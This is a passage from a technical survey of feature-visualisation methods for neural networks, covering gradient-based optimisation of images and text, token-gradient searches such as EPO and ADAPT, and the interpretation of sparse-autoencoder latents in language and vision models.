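If $b(x_A)$ is B's activation on the optimised image, $b_{\text{top}}$ its average on A's best photographs and $b_{\text{rand}}$ its average on random photographs, the transfer score is

$$T = \frac{b(x_A) - b_{\text{rand}}}{b_{\text{top}} - b_{\text{rand}}}.$$

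Suppose the optimised image activates A three times as strongly as the best photograph does, and B's activation is 1 on random photographs, 9 on the photographs that activate A most, and 3 on the optimised image. The score is then (3 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.25. Although the image activates A strongly, the later layers do not process it as they process the photographs.

| B's response to A's best photographs | B's response to the optimised image | Likely explanation |
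|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The effect of the optimised image carries over to B |
| Strong | Weak | The image activates A through a pattern that does not carry over to B, or it also suppresses B |
| Weak | Strong | B responds to something in the image that the photographs lack |
| Weak | Weak | The match is poor, so the test is uninformative |

No published study seems to have run this test on optimised images. In the closest work, *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one layer of a small vision transformer to its other layers and checked whether each latent still ranked natural images in the same order. A low score can mean that the feature has disappeared or that the later layer stores it in a different direction, so they also trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and kept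 the higher of the two scores. The transfer test could likewise use both A's original direction and a separately learned match.

Skip connections can make the test too easy, because if A and B have similar directions, much of B's activation may be a copy of A's. The researcher should project the stream at each layer onto B's direction and subtract the value at A's layer from the value at B's layer, for the photographs as well as the optimised image. Images optimised for unrelated latents in A's layer would be a useful control. If they activate B just as strongly, B may be responding to a texture that all the optimised images share.

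Unlike the path-similarity check on Inception-V1, this test follows a single feature beyond the target. A low score is more informative than a high one because A helps to cause B, so even an adversarial pattern that activates A may also activate B. A high score shows that the optimised image has the expected effect later in the network, but the image may still look nothing like the content that activates A in photographs.

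## Optimising text instead of images

Gradient ascent works on images because a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there are no intermediate words between "green" and "red". To apply it to text, some researchers optimise the vectors that a language model uses for its tokens, then convert the result back to words. Others keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to choose which ones to try next.

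### Why an optimised embedding may match no word

Gradient ascent can change a token's embedding, the vector stored for that token, just as it changes pixels. But GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so almost every point in its embedding space matches no token. To get readable text, the researcher has to replace the optimised embedding with that of a nearby token, which can make the activation vanish.

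Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the target is

$$f(e) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_1 + e_2 - 1), \qquad \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2} \le \sqrt{2}.$$

The best embedding is (1, 1), with an activation of 1. If the vocabulary has three tokens, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.4, −0.2), the first two are nearest to the optimum, but both have an activation of 0. The third is further away but has an activation of 0.2, so rounding to the nearest token misses the best one.

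The nearest tokens can also form a fluent but irrelevant text. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) optimised sequences of embeddings that made GPT-2 Large perform a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a penalty that pulled the embeddings towards an unrelated text. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, while the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text almost word for word. The nearest tokens can therefore be a poor guide to what an embedding does, although they may not be as misleading in ordinary optimisation, which has no such penalty. The effect was also much weaker for texts of four tokens.

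Rounding works much better when a real text fits the target exactly. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover ten-token texts from the vectors that GPT-2 small computes for them in its last layer. They optimised one embedding at a time until it reproduced the vector at its position, then ran the nearest tokens through the model and kept the first one that matched. They recovered 66.9 per cent of the texts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered about 84 per cent.

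Even in this task, some embeddings reproduced the vector closely but were nearest to the wrong token. Feature visualisation is harder because its target is usually a single number, and the embedding that maximises that number may not be near any token.

### Two studies of BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to guide the optimiser back to real words. They used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of token embeddings. Leaving out the random noise that the technique also adds, the mixture is

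$$e = \sum_v p_v E_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{\exp(s_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u/T)},$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, $s_v$ is a score that the optimiser adjusts, and $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 73 and 27 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, the first gets more than 99.9 per cent. Lowering the temperature during the run lets the optimiser explore mixtures first and then forces it to settle on one token.

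Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so the optimiser only had to improve on a good input, but it often failed. Changing one word succeeded more often than changing the whole sentence. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. They do not report success rates or which layers the neurons were in, so their results do not show whether depth made a difference.

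They found two likely causes. They tried every word in the vocabulary at one position in a sentence and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The optimiser had given "hands" a very low weight early on and could not recover it as the temperature fell, so it ended up choosing among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. In another sentence, the word "for" produced a high activation, but the tokens closest to it in embedding space did not. Gradient ascent has trouble finding such an isolated peak because the activation does not rise steadily towards it.

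The same technique worked fairly well when the target was all of a layer's activations for a known sentence. The sentence was easier to reconstruct from early layers than from late ones. From some layers, the technique recovered "interests" instead of "duties" and "venues" instead of "sites", preserving part of the meaning but not the exact word. It can therefore find sensible words when the target contains enough information about them.

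In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised a single token that did not have to match any entry in BERT's vocabulary. They placed it between BERT's two special markers and represented it by 30,522 weights, one for each vocabulary entry, which could take any value. Each run took 5,000 steps of gradient ascent with no penalty.

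The study's targets, described as neurons, were coordinates of the 768-number output of the last matrix in each layer. They were not feed-forward neurons, so they were not preferred coordinates. The study sampled 77 coordinates from each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in total, and compared each optimised input with every word in the vocabulary.

The optimised inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most activating word for each coordinate. The optimised vectors were about 1.3 times as long as the word vectors, which is far too little to explain a 33-fold difference. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7 per cent of the coordinates, the nearest word was not the most activating one.

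The gap narrowed slightly with depth. The activation of the optimised inputs fell by about 1.9 per layer, while that of the best words hardly changed. The optimised inputs' similarity to the nearest word rose to 0.159 in the last layer, but many unrelated words are at least that similar to each other.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single coordinates do not encode words, and they call the optimised vectors "maximally faithful" interpretations. The second claim is too strong, because no text can produce these vectors. They show what could activate a coordinate, but not what does so when BERT reads a sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial inputs. The comparison also used isolated words, and a phrase in context might activate a coordinate much more than any single word does.

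They then optimised inputs to maximise the average activation of groups of coordinates. They formed one group for each of 100 target words, choosing the coordinates that the word activated most relative to the highest activation any word produced in each coordinate.

| Coordinates in the group | Target word is nearest to the optimised input, % | Target word is among the 20 nearest, % |
|---|---|---|
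| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 48 | 63 |
| 250 | 67 | 75 |
| 450 | 65 | 68 |

The researchers suggest that BERT may encode words in groups of 250 to 450 neurons. But they chose each group because the target word activated it, so recovering the word is partly circular, as they point out. The experiment is better evidence about the method than about how BERT encodes words, since it shows that gradient ascent can find a word if the target involves enough coordinates. The successful reconstructions from whole layers are consistent with this.

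Another check is to repeat the optimisation on a model with random weights. The web page *Language Model Features* reports that gradient ascent on embeddings gave the same tokens for an untrained Llama model as for the trained one, so those tokens cannot reflect anything the model learned. For coordinates 0, 1 and 2, the tokens were the first three entries in Llama's vocabulary, in order, which suggests that they come from the conversion procedure and not from the coordinates.

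Finding the best single token doesn't require gradients, because every token can be tried. The same page describes running all 50,257 tokens through the smallest GPT-2 in about two seconds, which found different top tokens from gradient search. But there are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, so longer texts need a more selective search.

### How token-gradient search works

Token-gradient search estimates the effect of every possible single-token swap at once, then tests only the most promising ones. The estimation method comes from *HotFlip* (2017), which used it to change single characters in a text.

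Optimising text starts with one-hot encoding, which represents a token as a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. The token's own entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix gives the same embedding as looking up the token by its number. The token's number has no useful gradient because it must be a whole number, but every entry in the one-hot list has a gradient, including those that are 0.

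Let $e_p$ be the embedding at position $p$. If the current token is $u$, the estimated change from replacing it with $v$ is

$$\Delta_{p,v} \approx (E_v - E_u)\cdot \nabla_{e_p} f.$$

The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current text through the model and measure the target's activation.
2. Run backpropagation to get the gradient for every vocabulary entry at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the highest estimates.
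4. Make a set of candidate texts, each with one token replaced by a token from the shortlist.
5. Run the candidates through the model to measure their actual activations.
6. Keep the best text and return to step 2.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a version that tests every shortlisted token for one position, which takes *k* forward passes. They note that making the shortlist takes only about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass. For a 12-token text and GPT-2's vocabulary, those two passes are enough to rank about 600,000 possible swaps.

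The forward passes are necessary because swapping a token can change the embedding by a large amount, and the gradient gives a reliable estimate only for small changes. Suppose the target is $f(e) = e_1e_2$ and the current embedding is (1, 1), where the activation and both components of the gradient are 1. For a token at (3, 0), the estimated change is 2 − 1 = +1, but the activation falls to 0. For a token at (1, 1.5), the estimate is +0.5, which is correct. The first token ranks higher on the shortlist, but the forward passes show that the second is better.

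In practice, the ranking is noisy. Cardoso and colleagues found that swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the shortlist, although the top ranks contained more of the largest gains. The search can also get stuck when an improvement requires changing two tokens together, because it changes only one at a time. But it tests only texts made of real tokens, so nothing is lost by rounding at the end.

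### Adding a penalty for unnatural text

A search that considers only activation usually ends in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which combines token-gradient search with a penalty for improbable text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log m(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i}).$$

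Here $m(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i})$ is the probability a language model assigns to the next token given the previous ones, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The average $C$ is the text's cross-entropy, which is lower for more predictable text.

The weight $\lambda$ determines which text scores highest. Suppose a fluent text has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4, while a garbled one has an activation of 9 and a cross-entropy of 9. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the garbled text scores higher, 4.5 to 3. At $\lambda = 1$, the fluent text scores higher, 1 to 0. Thompson and colleagues saw no reliable way to choose the weight in advance, so they used eight weights between 0.1 and 10 in the same run.

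EPO keeps one 12-token text for each weight, starting from random tokens. In each round, it makes 32 altered copies of every text, using a shortlist of 512 tokens per position. It then selects the best of all 256 copies for each weight, so the same copy can be selected for several weights. Every 30 rounds, it keeps only one text and restarts from there, which helps it escape local maxima. A run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card and returns texts ranging from fluent ones with modest activations to garbled ones with high activations.

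Thompson and colleagues studied Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and also used it to measure fluency. Twelve-token excerpts from its training corpus, the Pile, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treated texts below about 6 as reasonably natural. *ContextBench* reports that cross-entropy agrees closely with human ratings of fluency, but warns that very low values often come from repeating the same word.

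For neuron 0 in layer 2, the text "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" had an activation of 2.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.4. That cross-entropy is within the natural range, but the text still does not make much sense. The text that activated the neuron most strongly had an activation of 6.7 and a cross-entropy of 12.0, and consisted mostly of words and fragments run together.

### Sixty runs on one neuron

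Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10, changing only the random starting texts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5. The worst runs therefore missed texts that activate the neuron much more strongly.

In the strong results, the neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo", as well as to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example, if" also produced high activations. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several of these phrases and that their effects add up. Such combinations are rare in ordinary writing, so a corpus search would probably miss them.

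This interpretation holds only for activations above about 5, which almost always involved phrases of this kind. Many other texts produced activations up to that level, but they do not appear among the strongest examples. A run that stopped at 2.4 could therefore have worked as designed and still returned a text unrelated to those examples.

At a cross-entropy of about 4, typical of natural text, the optimised texts produced activations in this neuron 1 to 1.5 higher than the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. Less natural optimised texts produced even higher activations.

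Neuron 1000 in layer 3 remained hard to interpret because its optimised texts did not suggest a common theme. The texts that activated it most strongly contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". The optimised texts again activated the neuron more strongly than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6. Both targets are feed-forward neurons, which have preferred coordinates, but that was not enough to make this one interpretable.

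To see which tokens mattered, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and measured how far the activation fell. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the exact token is important. If some replacements cause no drop, the token may be filler, or other tokens may work equally well. The layer 3 neuron depended mainly on the last few tokens. This check helps a reader ignore irrelevant words, but it does not explain why "nodal" and "1:" activate the same neuron.

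### Random directions in the residual stream

Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on 50 random directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream at each of seven layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28), maximising the projection of the normalised stream on each direction. They compared EPO with 1,024 random texts and with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile.

Some directions are easier to activate than others, so they rescaled each result by the random texts:

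$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $a$ is the projection, and $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of random texts. If random texts average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a text with a projection of 5 scores 6.

EPO scored well above random texts in every layer, but its scores were substantially lower in the middle layers. The search may have had more trouble there, or real text may be unable to move the stream as far in those directions. The scale could also contribute, because the same increase in projection gives a lower score in a layer where random texts vary more. Thompson and colleagues give results by layer only for EPO. If scores for the Pile fell by the same amount in the middle layers, the search would be a less likely cause.

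With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO found higher projections than searching the Pile did. When the optimised texts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, searching the Pile found slightly higher projections, although the results overlapped heavily. Much of EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from unnatural text. The result for the layer 10 neuron was different, so the benefit of optimisation depends on the target.

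### How much to trust a single run

The activation from one run is only a lower limit on what the target can reach. A low value may mean that the target responds weakly to all text, or that the search got stuck. Thompson and colleagues published a single run for each of six further neurons, so the texts they found may be far from the ones that activate those neurons most strongly. Cardoso and colleagues found that even runs from the same starting text can diverge considerably.

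Repeating the search reduces this risk. If half of all runs get stuck, the chance that five independent runs all get stuck is about 3 per cent. Five runs of EPO take about 17 minutes. If the strongest texts from different runs share a theme, that theme is more credible than one seen in a single text. If they differ, the neuron may respond to several things, and showing only the best text would hide this.

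Optimised text should activate the target at least as strongly as the best dataset example does. If a fluent optimised text activates it less than a sentence from the corpus, the search has missed a better natural input, and the optimised text should not count as the input that activates the target most. If only garbled text activates the target more than the corpus does, the result shows how the target responds to unusual input rather than to ordinary writing.

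Changing the penalty weight can change the interpretation even when the neuron and the starting text stay the same. Publishing one text without its cross-entropy hides the choice of weight. It is more informative to publish three texts with their activations and the number of runs: the optimised text with the highest activation below a fixed cross-entropy, the optimised text with the highest activation overall, and the dataset example with the highest activation.

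## Visualising the features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a new set of targets for feature visualisation in the layer it is trained on. Each latent responds to a learned direction in that layer's activation space, so its meaning depends on how the SAE has divided up the activations rather than on whether the architecture has privileged axes. That division varies with the SAE's training and its random starting weights.

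### From a coordinate to a learned direction

For a single latent $i$, the encoder formula simplifies to

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i),$$

where $x$ is the layer's activation vector, $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix, and $c_i$ is a constant that combines the learned offsets. A raw coordinate is the special case in which $w_i$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, with no offset and no ReLU.

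Suppose $w_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c_i$ is −2. An image with the activations (3, 1) gives the latent a value of 1.8 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.6, and an image with (1, 3) gives it 0.6 + 2.4 − 2 = 1. The first coordinate is higher for the first image, but the latent is higher for the second, so the two targets would lead to different visualisations. While the latent is active, its gradient with respect to the pixels $u$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates' gradients:

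$$\nabla_u f_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\nabla_u x_j.$$

The rest of the recipe stays the same, but the activation ratio becomes harder to interpret. If the best photograph has a projection of 3 on $w_i$ and the optimised image has a projection of 4, the ratio of the projections is 1.33. With an offset of −2, the activations are 1 and 2, so the activation ratio is 2 for the same images.

Latents are also zero on most inputs, so a random starting image often gives no gradient. The optimiser can avoid this by maximising $w_i \cdot x + c_i$ without the ReLU until the latent becomes active. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, keeps only the $k$ largest of these sums for each input and sets the rest to zero, so a latent with a sum of 5 is inactive if $k$ others have larger sums.

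Training a separate SAE on each module of a transformer could make comparisons between modules fairer, because targets from queries, keys and values would then have preferred coordinates, as feed-forward neurons already do. If latents learned from queries gave clear images while raw query coordinates gave noise, the choice of coordinates would be a likely cause of the noise. If both gave noise, the cause would more probably be the optimisation or the autoencoder. The comparison would still not be entirely fair, since latents learned from queries and keys depend on how those vectors happen to be scaled.

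### What depends on the autoencoder

An SAE reproduces a layer's activations only approximately, and its latents cannot show what the reconstruction leaves out. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used only autoencoders that left less than 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed more latents, or more of them active at once, to reach the same accuracy, although the last two layers needed fewer. Autoencoders of the same size may therefore reconstruct some layers less accurately than others, which could be mistaken for a difference between the layers themselves.

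The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward module of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

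Features that fail to reappear across training runs seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. But they were not just noise, because SAEs trained with different seeds often divided the same small subspace in different ways.

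For example, one autoencoder might represent a plane with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). An activation of (3, 4) then gives the latents values of 3 and 4 in the first autoencoder and about 4.9 and 0.7 in the second. Visualisations of the individual latents would differ, but the length of the projection onto the plane is 5 in both cases. If a latent does not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a second seed, that length may be a better target for visualisation than the latent.

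Similarly, Flovik found that ten autoencoders trained for ResNet-18 with different seeds learned distinct sets of latents, yet suppressing each one's main latent for the class "church" affected the network's predictions in nearly the same way. A latent's visualisation could therefore look different after the autoencoder is retrained, even if the latent's effect on the output is nearly the same.

### How ADAPT searches for text

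In 2024, researchers applied Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the token-gradient search with a fluency penalty, to SAE latents. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting texts as moderately interpretable. They designed ADAPT because they found that existing searches often got stuck on SAE latents. A latent may respond strongly to only one token in the vocabulary, and the search may have little to guide it until it finds that token.

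ADAPT works in three stages:

1. **Beam search.** The search starts from 5,000 single-token texts. It repeatedly extends the best ones with tokens that the language model considers likely, and keeps the texts that activate the latent most. It also inserts tokens in the middle. If a latent responded only to "foo", a search that could only add tokens at the end would tend to produce "foo foo foo", whereas a better text might change the words before a single "foo".
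2. **Token swaps.** In each of 25 rounds, the search makes 32 altered copies of every text. Half of the rounds on average use swaps proposed by the gradient, and the others use tokens that the language model itself predicts.
3. **Selection within groups.** The search keeps ten texts in three groups that descend from separate beam searches. Each group has two guaranteed places. Texts that improve most on their group's previous best compete for the rest, with a limit per group, so near-copies of one early success cannot take over.

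ADAPT also uses a fluency penalty that starts weak and grows during the run. The penalty does not apply to texts whose cross-entropy is below a chosen threshold.

Cardoso and colleagues targeted 486 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers (3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25), using public autoencoders with about 16,000 latents per layer. They chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. The target length was about ten tokens for every method, and a run took about 80 seconds on one graphics card under good conditions.

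| Method | Beats plain token-gradient search, % of latents | Loses to ADAPT, % of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain token-gradient search | – | 70.4 |
| Beam search without gradients | 43.6 | 84.0 |
| EPO | 36.8 | 78.6 |
| ADAPT | 70.4 | – |

The comparison is based only on activation, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because part of its search goes towards fluent texts with lower activations, while plain search optimises six texts independently and reports the best one. The experiments also compare complete methods, so they don't show how much each part of ADAPT contributes.

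### Search failure can look like an effect of depth

Latents in later layers typically have much higher activations, so Cardoso and colleagues compared layers by activation ratio. Plain token-gradient search was the best of the three older methods in the early layers, but it did worse towards the end of the model, where beam search was slightly better. ADAPT did about as well as, or better than, every other method in every layer, and its performance varied less with depth.

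Part of the apparent effect of depth therefore arises because the search misses better inputs. Suppose plain search reaches 60 per cent of the best dataset activation for a late latent, and ADAPT reaches 90 per cent. Someone who used only plain search might wrongly conclude that short texts can't activate the latent strongly. The same problem could affect images, where Ghiasi and colleagues applied one recipe at every depth.

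Repeating the same search also gives different results. Cardoso and colleagues ran plain search several times from the same starting text on 50 latents from the last three of their layers. The median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 20 per cent of the latent's highest activation in the corpus. Difficult latents were over-represented in the sample, so easier ones may vary less. Starting from text that the model had generated gave a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of cases, but it doesn't make a single run reliable.

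All of ADAPT's targets were residual-stream latents from one model, so these results do not show whether SAEs make attention and feed-forward modules equally easy to visualise. A fair test would apply several search methods to autoencoders of similar accuracy in each module, since the best method may depend on the module as well as the layer.

### Does a higher activation mean a more readable text?

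Cardoso and colleagues also checked whether ADAPT's higher activations made the texts more useful to a reader. Three raters, one of them a co-author, judged texts for 60 latents: the 50 difficult ones and 10 more with an activation ratio above 1. For each latent, they saw texts from plain search, plain search with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT, in random order. They also saw dataset examples and an explanation written by the research team. They scored the texts from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples).

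For plain search, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645. Texts with an activation ratio above 1 were mostly easy to interpret, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. Raters scored ADAPT's texts significantly higher than those from either version of plain search. The raters agreed moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

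With a correlation of 0.645, activation accounts linearly for about 42 per cent of the variation in ratings, so it is a helpful but incomplete guide to them. Adding ten latents because of their high activations may have strengthened the correlation. Because raters already had an explanation and examples, the ratings measure how well a text illustrates a known pattern, not whether someone could discover the pattern from the optimised text alone or predict the latent's response to other texts.

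The fluency penalty did not help plain search. Cardoso and colleagues tried four constant penalty weights between 0.3 and 9, and larger weights led to lower activations. At a weight of 1, the ratings did not change significantly. Plain search usually produced gibberish, but a reader could often still pick out the relevant words.

This doesn't settle whether ADAPT's own penalty is useful, because that penalty starts weak and applies only above a threshold. Fluency may also matter more for other targets. To learn when a latent is active in ordinary writing, a researcher still needs texts that could plausibly occur in it.

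### When examples and labels suggest the wrong feature

*ContextBench* tests fluent activation on 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All of them come from layer 14 or later, so the results cannot show how performance changes across a model's full depth. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. Within that range, EPO produced a higher activation than the strongest corpus examples for 95 per cent of latents, and higher than plain token-gradient search for 92 per cent.

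That seems to contradict the *ADAPT* results, where plain search beat EPO on 63 per cent of latents. The main difference is probably the fluency limit in *ContextBench*, which excludes most of plain search's texts. EPO is better when the text has to look reasonably natural, but several independent plain searches may be better when only activation matters. However, the cross-entropy limit of 9 is generous. Thompson and colleagues treated texts as reasonably natural below about 6, although they used a different language model to measure cross-entropy.

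*ContextBench* also describes two versions of EPO that add language models to the search. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites EPO's texts every 50 rounds. In the other, EPO keeps the tokens that activate the latent most, and a model that fills gaps in text regenerates many of the others every 15 rounds. The gap-filling version beat standard EPO on 60 per cent of latents, and the GPT-4o version did so on 57 per cent. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when no single swap would improve the text.

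Giving GPT-4o the corpus examples and an automatic description of the latent, without gradients, worked much less well. Its texts beat the strongest corpus examples for only 17 per cent of latents. Sometimes the description misled GPT-4o. One latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its published description suggested something else. For another latent, the corpus examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past.

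The celebrity example shows that optimisation can reveal when a label based on corpus examples is too narrow. But famous people from the past might activate the latent more strongly only in unusual combinations of words. Comparing the latent's average activation on ordinary sentences about each group would show whether the broader label also describes its normal behaviour.

Some latents can also be combined. Cardoso and colleagues optimised texts for two latents at once, using a score that rewards balance:

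$$\big(f_i^{0.1} + f_j^{0.1}\big)^{10}.$$

If two latents both have activations of 5, the score is 5,120, while activations of 10 and 0 give a score of only 10, although both pairs have the same sum. For one latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the resulting text contained "Stark magnet", a reference to the Marvel character Tony Stark. Two latents that each respond to one particular token can be impossible to combine, because they may never be active at the same position.

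### Optimised images for latents

Optimised images of SAE latents are much rarer than optimised texts. Besides the golf-ball latent in ResNet-18, Flovik studied latents of ViT-B/16's class token after the last block, but published only heat maps of photographs for them. The maps highlighted churches and dogs for the corresponding classes, so the latents appear to have recognisable meanings. No one has tested whether gradient ascent can produce clear images for them.

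Flovik's encoder has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative. If the main latent for a class is strongly negative on images of that class, maximising it would move the optimised image away from the class. The researcher would have to minimise it instead, so it makes sense to check the latent's sign on dataset examples first.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, directly compared the raw channels of one attention layer in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the latents of an SAE trained on that layer. To visualise them, they optimised the compressed version of each image that the diffusion model works on, not its pixels.

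| Target | What the optimised images showed | Highest activation | Activation in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | 14.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly-like shapes at one step, noise at two others | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| SAE latent 9984 | Strokes from top left to bottom right | 10.6 | At most 3 to 4 |

Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the optimiser found adversarial patterns for the raw channels, since the channels' activations were far above normal. But latent 9984 also reached about three times its normal maximum activation, and its images were still clear. So a high activation alone doesn't show whether an image is adversarial.

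The dataset examples for latent 9984 shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the composition was hard to notice without the optimised images. Optimised images for other latents showed human figures, roses and cables. Most images for raw channels showed no recognisable object that matched the dataset examples.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski made the starting images by strengthening the chosen feature while the generator drew a picture. Without these starting images, the visualisations of both raw channels and latents turned into noise. Some of the content could therefore come from the generator, as with the image priors discussed earlier. For latent 9984, however, the strengthened pictures had no consistent diagonal structure, so the starting image alone does not explain the strokes.

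Raw channels and latents also needed different settings. Raw channels benefited from a total variation penalty and a blurred gradient. Latents did better without either, but benefited from a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the compressed image close to normal. One latent's visualisation changed from a muddy texture to a cable-like shape that matched its dataset examples under this penalty and stronger random transformations. Using the same settings for raw channels and latents could therefore make either look worse than it is.

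The researchers chose all these settings by eye, using the first 30 raw channels and 30 latents, which may favour images that are attractive or easy to name. The comparison would be more reliable with blind ratings, or with a test of whether people can predict each target's activation on new pictures.

### Reading latents in a vision transformer

When the researchers labelled latents for the residual replacement model, they found that showing the whole image that most activated a latent was often uninformative in early layers, because the latent might be active in only one small patch. They therefore also showed the most strongly activating patches, and added class labels, which helped more in late layers.

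Optimising an image to maximise an early latent's activation summed over all patches could fill the image with copies of a tiny pattern. Maximising the activation at only one patch would leave most of the image irrelevant, but cropping the result to that patch would make it easier to compare with natural patches.

The researchers decided against using optimised images, citing evidence that they are less helpful than natural examples and harder to interpret in vision transformers. But the studies they cite, by Borowski and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues, tested convolutional networks rather than SAE latents in a transformer, so the question remains open.

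In a blind test, the researchers scored 640 visualisations per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or uninterpretable, and sixteen people without expertise in the field did the same task. Both groups found latents more interpretable than raw neurons, so the result doesn't depend only on the researchers' own judgement.

Some latents respond to position, which an optimised image cannot show properly. In early layers, some latents are active in a particular row, column or patch whatever the image contains. Gradient ascent might still find a texture that raises their activation slightly, and a reader could mistake that texture for the feature. Averaging a latent's activation at each position over many photographs shows which positions it responds to.

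Curve detectors show why it is useful to test a latent on more than its strongest input. Researchers measured how latents in an early layer responded to synthetic curves at many angles. Each detector responded most at a certain angle, and together they covered all directions. An optimised image might show the curve that activates a detector most, but only the full set of measurements shows how quickly its activation falls as the curve rotates.

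The patch where a latent is most active may not contain what activates it, as the "roaring face" example showed. In a further test, Han and colleagues inserted patches into an image. The patches that their tracing method identified as causes restored the activation better than the patches where the latent was most active. The same method could show which parts of an optimised image help activate the latent and which are filler.

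Researchers can also test a label by removing the latent and observing what happens to the network. In the residual replacement model, a latent for graffiti contributed to the class "freight car", since freight cars in the training photographs often have graffiti on them. Removing such misleading latents for seven classes made the network better at distinguishing real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent.
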